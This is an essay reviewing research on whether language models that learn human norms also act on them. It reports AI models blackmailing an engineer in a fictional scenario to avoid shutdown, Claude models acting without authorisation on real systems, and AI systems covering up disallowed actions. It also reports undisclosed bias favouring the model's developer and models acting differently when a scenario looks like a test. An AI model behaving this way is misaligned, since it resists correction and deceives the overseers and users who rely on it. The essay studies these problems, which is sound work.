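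This last step is less secure than the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function can fit any behavior if it is paired with a suitable planner, but they only argue that sensible accounts are complicated. A program's length also depends on the programming language, so the sensible account could be the shortest in some language, though they think that language would have to be very contrived.

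Writing is also a kind of conduct. In one story that Hu and colleagues used, a father says "it is so pleasant here" while his children fight in the back of the car. He may enjoy the noise and mean what he says, or hate it and mean the opposite. The first two rows of the table show the same reversal. A reader would normally use the rest of the story to decide, but someone who makes no assumptions about how people express themselves could take the rest of the story to mean its opposite too.

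The result also limits Andreas's argument. Training rewards a model for representing what an author wants only as far as this improves its predictions, and a completely reversed account of those wants predicts exactly the same words. This would affect a developer who tried to extract people's values from the model and build a system to pursue them, but it wouldn't affect the model's forecasts of what people will say or do.

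### Could a model learn the missing assumptions?

People face the same problem, yet they constantly judge one another's motives and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which don't come from observation alone. For example, nearly everyone assumes that a man who walks into a glass door didn't want to.

Text is full of traces of these assumptions. People write "I meant to reply but forgot" or "He only did it to spite her", and to predict such sentences a model has to learn which acts people regard as slips and which motives they find believable. These sentences are just more conduct, and taking them at face value is an assumption. But a model can pick up that assumption without proving it, because it only has to interpret people roughly as they interpret each other.

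This is probably enough for learning norms, because blame depends on the motives people attribute to someone, whether or not they are right. If everyone in the restaurant believes that the waiter tripped, they will forgive him. A model that has learned how a community attributes motives can predict this, though it will also have learned the community's mistakes.

So far models have learned these assumptions only in part. Wu and Dreher's five models had probably been trained on far more text about whistleblowers than any of the participants had read, but they didn't reproduce people's suspicion of a doctor who goes to a newspaper. The assumptions also differ between communities. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so a model trained mainly on American writing may misjudge how people elsewhere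 would explain someone's behaviour.

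## Does knowing a norm lead a model to act on it?

People often break norms that they know and understand, and a model could do the same. Philosophers disagree about whether someone can judge an act wrong and have no motivation to avoid it. Motivational internalists hold that anybody who sincerely judges an act wrong is moved, at least a little, not to do it. If a smoker agrees that it's wrong to smoke beside a pram and then does so without any reluctance, internalists conclude that he didn't mean it, or that by "wrong" he only meant "what other people call wrong". Externalists think he may have meant it. In their view, moral judgements motivate only people who care about doing right, just as judging a mushroom poisonous deters only people who want to live. They also point to severe depression, in which people may still believe that they ought to ring a friend but feel no inclination to do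 it.

The dispute persists because three plausible claims conflict. Moral judgements seem to be beliefs, they seem to motivate people, and a belief doesn't seem to motivate anyone without a desire. Externalists reject the second claim, and internalists reject one of the others.

If internalism is true, a model that writes "That would be wrong" and then does the thing anyway has not made a sincere judgement. This doesn't help a developer much, because the developer still has to find out whether a model's judgements are sincere, and the obvious way is to see what the model does. Moral distinctions inside base models affect the verdicts they give, but this doesn't show that those distinctions affect how a model acts.

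### Whose conduct does a text predictor learn?

Novels contain poisoners, court reports quote fraudsters, and some forum users boast about smoking on the bus. To predict such text, a model has to learn how people behave when they break a norm as well as when they follow it. It needs to know the norm in both cases, because someone who smokes on the bus also hides the cigarette when the inspector gets on.

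Prediction therefore teaches the norm without teaching the model to follow it. What a base model writes depends on the kind of document and character that the context suggests. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI facing shutdown resists in 60% of thrillers and 1% of technical reports. If a prompt makes a thriller 90% likely and a technical report 10% likely, the probability that the model continues with resistance is

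$$0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.541$$

If the prompt reads more like a technical report and the two percentages swap, the probability falls to about 7%, even though what the model has learned about right and wrong has not changed.

Post-training is meant to settle which character the model plays. *AI psychology with Jack Lindsey*, a podcast interview with the leader of an Anthropic team that studies how models think, covers how models learn to play a character and how they can slip into rogue ones.

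### Has part of the alignment problem been solved?

If models understand human values well, alignment might be easier than people once feared. Much of the argument about this concerns what researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about advanced AI, expected to be difficult.

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a device that can make any specified outcome happen. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't take instructions in English, so the user shows it her photograph and asks for her to be as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. Ruling out explosions doesn't help, because she then falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concluded, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

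Sixteen years later, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. Barnett distinguished two tasks: specifying a function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would, and getting an AI to care about maximising it. In Barnett's view, MIRI's researchers had expected both to be hard, but GPT-4 was already fairly good at the first. People can ask it whether an outcome is good and get a sensible answer, which makes it more useful than an AI that understands human values but might lie or stay silent about them. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

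Yudkowsky and two colleagues, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, say they never doubted that a powerful AI would understand human values. In a note added to the 2007 essay in 2024, Yudkowsky explains that the complexity of human values matters because of what developers have to get a superintelligence to *want*, not because of what it could predict. Soares has similarly said that most of the problem is pointing a powerful AI at anything at all, "rather than figuring out what to point it at". Barnett had already agreed that MIRI never expected AIs to lack an understanding of human values, so some of these replies rebutted a claim his post didn't make.

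The earlier writings, many of which Barnett quotes, give each side some support. Two passages clearly distinguish knowing human values from caring about them. In a 2013 essay, Bensinger described a superintelligence that comes to understand human values fully but still pursues the goal its programmers wrote when they understood less. A MIRI research agenda made the same point with an analogy. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they don't conclude that contraception is abhorrent.

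Other passages also treat specifying the goal as a serious difficulty. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares described the broom in *Fantasia*, which floods the room after Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron, as a "pretty realistic" depiction of AI. Soares said the critical work was both learning the right objective and connecting the AI to it. The 2007 essay is less clear. Its device fails because the user can't state the wish properly, so readers could reasonably think that stating it was a large part of the problem. But the essay also concludes that a safe genie has to share the user's values.

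Barnett therefore seems right that MIRI's researchers expected both tasks to be hard, and the researchers seem right that they never thought the first would be enough. Bensinger has also acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky expected AI to handle language this well so early.

How much a readable source of human judgements helps is a separate question. One critic in the discussion that followed objected that a program could also telephone a stranger and ask what is good, and that nobody thinks this would solve much of alignment. But a model can rate millions of responses while another model is in training, which a stranger can't do.

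A more serious problem is that a rater may be good enough for ordinary use but not for a powerful system that searches for the plans the rater scores highest. Suppose a rater gives its highest score to one disastrous plan in every 100,000 plans. Someone who asks about ten plans will almost certainly not encounter one. A system that searches ten million plans will find about a hundred, and may well choose one because of its high score. The exploding building is an error of this kind.

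Better knowledge of human values also makes bad goals easier to learn. A model that understands honesty well probably also understands how to seem honest to whoever is checking. If aiming to be honest and aiming to seem honest lead to the same answers throughout training, the training doesn't favor the first goal over the second. In that case, knowing human values doesn't determine how the model uses that knowledge.

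### Do models choose what they say they value?

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which show in their choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models, treating the principles a model gives in answer to a general question as its stated preferences and its decisions in detailed scenarios as its revealed ones. People's conduct often differs from what they say too, so such a gap in a model is not by itself evidence of anything peculiar to machines.

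*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) had models choose between two actions in everyday dilemmas, then choose again after the prompt named the values behind each action. For example, a model might first decide to praise a friend's terrible cooking, then change its mind after reading that one option represents kindness and the other honesty. Post-training generally made the two decisions agree more often, though not in Llama 3 8B, and larger models were usually more consistent. This is some evidence that post-training brings choices and values closer together. It doesn't show that the choices are good, since a model that always chose the crueller option would also be perfectly consistent.

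Reasoning before acting might close the gap. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) tests this by comparing the values a model states with those it expresses in dialogue, with and without reasoning first. It uses psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten broad values. It also tracks which values appear in both the reasoning and the dialogue, which appear only in the reasoning, and which appear only in the dialogue. For example, privacy would appear only in the reasoning if a model reasoned that a patient's privacy came first and then wrote an email giving the patient's name.

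A value can also influence a model's answer without the model mentioning it. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports this in several leading models. When users mentioned a possible investment and asked how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst, Claude models gave lower probabilities if the investment was in Anthropic, Claude's developer, than if it was in OpenAI. Neither the answers nor the written reasoning acknowledged the influence. These models could presumably explain why a forecaster shouldn't favour a particular company, but their forecasts didn't follow that norm. The paper doesn't claim that the models pursue such values reliably in other situations.

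All of these tests concern answers and dialogue. A gap between what a model knows and what it does is harder to dismiss when the model can send emails or run programs.

### Training on reasons

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In one version, an AI with access to email learns that a man called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Models that chose blackmail often recognised the problem in their written reasoning. One evidently knew the norm, since it noted that using personal information as leverage "could be considered blackmail", but it called this a grey area and went ahead because being shut down would stop it from achieving its goal.

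In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether Anthropic's post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that it had mostly failed to cover it. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. They think Claude treated the prompt in the unfamiliar setting as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories do. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which would not happen if the model reliably followed the norm.

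They then tried several kinds of further training on Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows the average rate of misconduct across three tests in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Further training | Tokens of training text | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better reasoning about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
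| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The first result is surprising because the model hardly improved even though every example showed an AI declining an opportunity very much like those in the tests. The best result for the least text came from conversations in which the *user* faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. In these, Claude wrote a response and then revised it to fit the relevant part of its "constitution", Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this revision, the rate of misconduct was 19%, barely better than with no further training. Most of the improvement evidently came from the quality of the advice rather than from discussing ethical dilemmas.

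Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right can work better than showing it the action alone. Their comparison supports this, since both sets of dilemmas showed good conduct. But the instructions that produced the better reasoning also called for openness, respect for rules and deference to people, so the two sets may have differed in more than their explanations.

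Training on dilemmas similar to the tests improved the test scores but did not reduce misconduct on separate automated audits, so developers could have thought the model was safer than it was. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misconduct on a broader assessment. This is better evidence that conduct changed, because neither the advice nor most of the assessment resembled the blackmail scenario.

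### From reciting principles to following them

The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Training on a large, carefully made collection of this material lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues had found that training on documents about well-behaved AIs improves a model's choices between written options. These results show a similar improvement in how a model acts when it has simulated tools.

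A model might memorise a constitution without internalising it. Models that could recall more of Claude's constitution also tended to blackmail less, which Kutasov and colleagues take as a sign that the models had partly internalised it. The correlation can't show that knowing the constitution caused the better conduct, because training on more documents could improve recall and conduct for different reasons. Reinforcement learning, for instance, improved recall but not scores on open-ended questions about values, and the researchers don't fully understand why.

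Models also gave different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?" The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, a later and better-behaved model. This is close to the difference between knowing a norm and being motivated by it, because the model can describe the values of the character it is supposed to be but doesn't fully answer as that character.

### How far does the training carry over?

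Claude Opus 4.5 never resorted to misconduct in these tests, but Kutasov and colleagues caution that this doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, evhub (2025) had already judged most models at the time "pretty well aligned" but was very worried about future ones.

Later models gave more reason for concern. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes incidents in which Claude models acted without authorisation on real computer systems to weak operational security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The models were being tested without their usual cyber safeguards, but a model that had fully adopted the norm against breaking into other people's computers shouldn't have needed a separate barrier to stop it.

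Lindsey (December 2026) judged in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned that AI systems have tried to cover up disallowed actions, which suggests that a model has some representation of the rule and is using it to hide the violation.

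This judgement is compatible with the success of the ethical advice. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious training carried over poorly, and they tried many variants before finding ones that did better. Their experiments show that good conduct can spread beyond the situations in the training text, but Lindsey's assessment suggests that developers still can't count on it. Both the experiments and the assessment come from Anthropic and mainly concern Claude, so other companies' models might respond differently.

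It is also getting harder to tell why a model behaved well. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model that rejects blackmail as wrong and one that rejects it because the scenario looks like a test could produce the same transcript. The researchers reduced this problem in the main experiments by using models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario.

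### Where do the concepts and the conduct come from?

Three million tokens is very little text for a language model; Llama 3.1 was trained on about five million times as much. So little advice could hardly have taught Claude what blackmail is, why people condemn it, or what a decent colleague would do instead. Claude had probably learned all this in pretraining, and the advice made it more likely to use that knowledge when deciding what to do. On this account, a model learns the concepts from the distribution of text, and further training determines which of them govern its behaviour.

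Text can teach a model conduct as well as judgement. The advice and the stories were both text, and the models learned from both by predicting it. But somebody chose this text because it showed the conduct they wanted, whereas ordinary writing includes the blackmailers as well. A model trained on a representative sample of what people write can learn how blackmailers and better-behaved people act, but not which of them it should imitate.

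The division isn't complete, because further training can also change how a model represents moral concepts. A concept that predicts verdicts well may also be too crude to guide action. If a model learns from thrillers that blackmail involves threats and envelopes of photographs, it may not recognise a polite email about Kyle's affair as blackmail, even if post-training has strongly discouraged blackmail.

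### Does alignment require language?

LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that robust value alignment requires linguistic communication. Developers usually train a system with an objective function, a formula that measures how well the system is doing. The formula is only a stand-in for what they want, so a system can score well on it while doing something terrible.

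Parents face a similar problem with their children, who have human-level intelligence, may not share their values, and are only partly under their control. Yet parents pass on many subtle norms, and LaCroix attributes much of this to language. Aligning values is partly a problem of coordination, and simple signals are enough only when the values are simple. Language lets people combine words in new ways, so they can state a goal as precisely as they need. For example, "Get my mother out without hurting her, and save the dog if you can" is easy to say but very hard to write as a formula. Language also lets people tell each other how others have behaved, which helps cooperation last.

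These are good reasons to think that language helps, but they don't show that it is necessary. LaCroix allows for this, and holds that the arguments at least make it plausible that language is highly valuable for alignment. Language certainly isn't sufficient. When people can say anything without penalty, communication works best if both sides gain from being understood. Two friends who want to meet can settle on a café with one message, but the message is useless if one of them is trying to avoid the other. A system with different aims from ours could likewise use language to *appear* aligned.

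LaCroix is also concerned with communication between agents, while a model in pretraining only reads what people have written to one another. Documents that explain a constitution are closer to what LaCroix has in mind, because in them developers tell the model what they want and why, though it can't ask them questions. Once the model is in use, it can ask questions of the people it works for. If it is planning a party and finds that the hall bans smoking, for example, it can ask the host whether any guests smoke and whether to look for a hall with a terrace.
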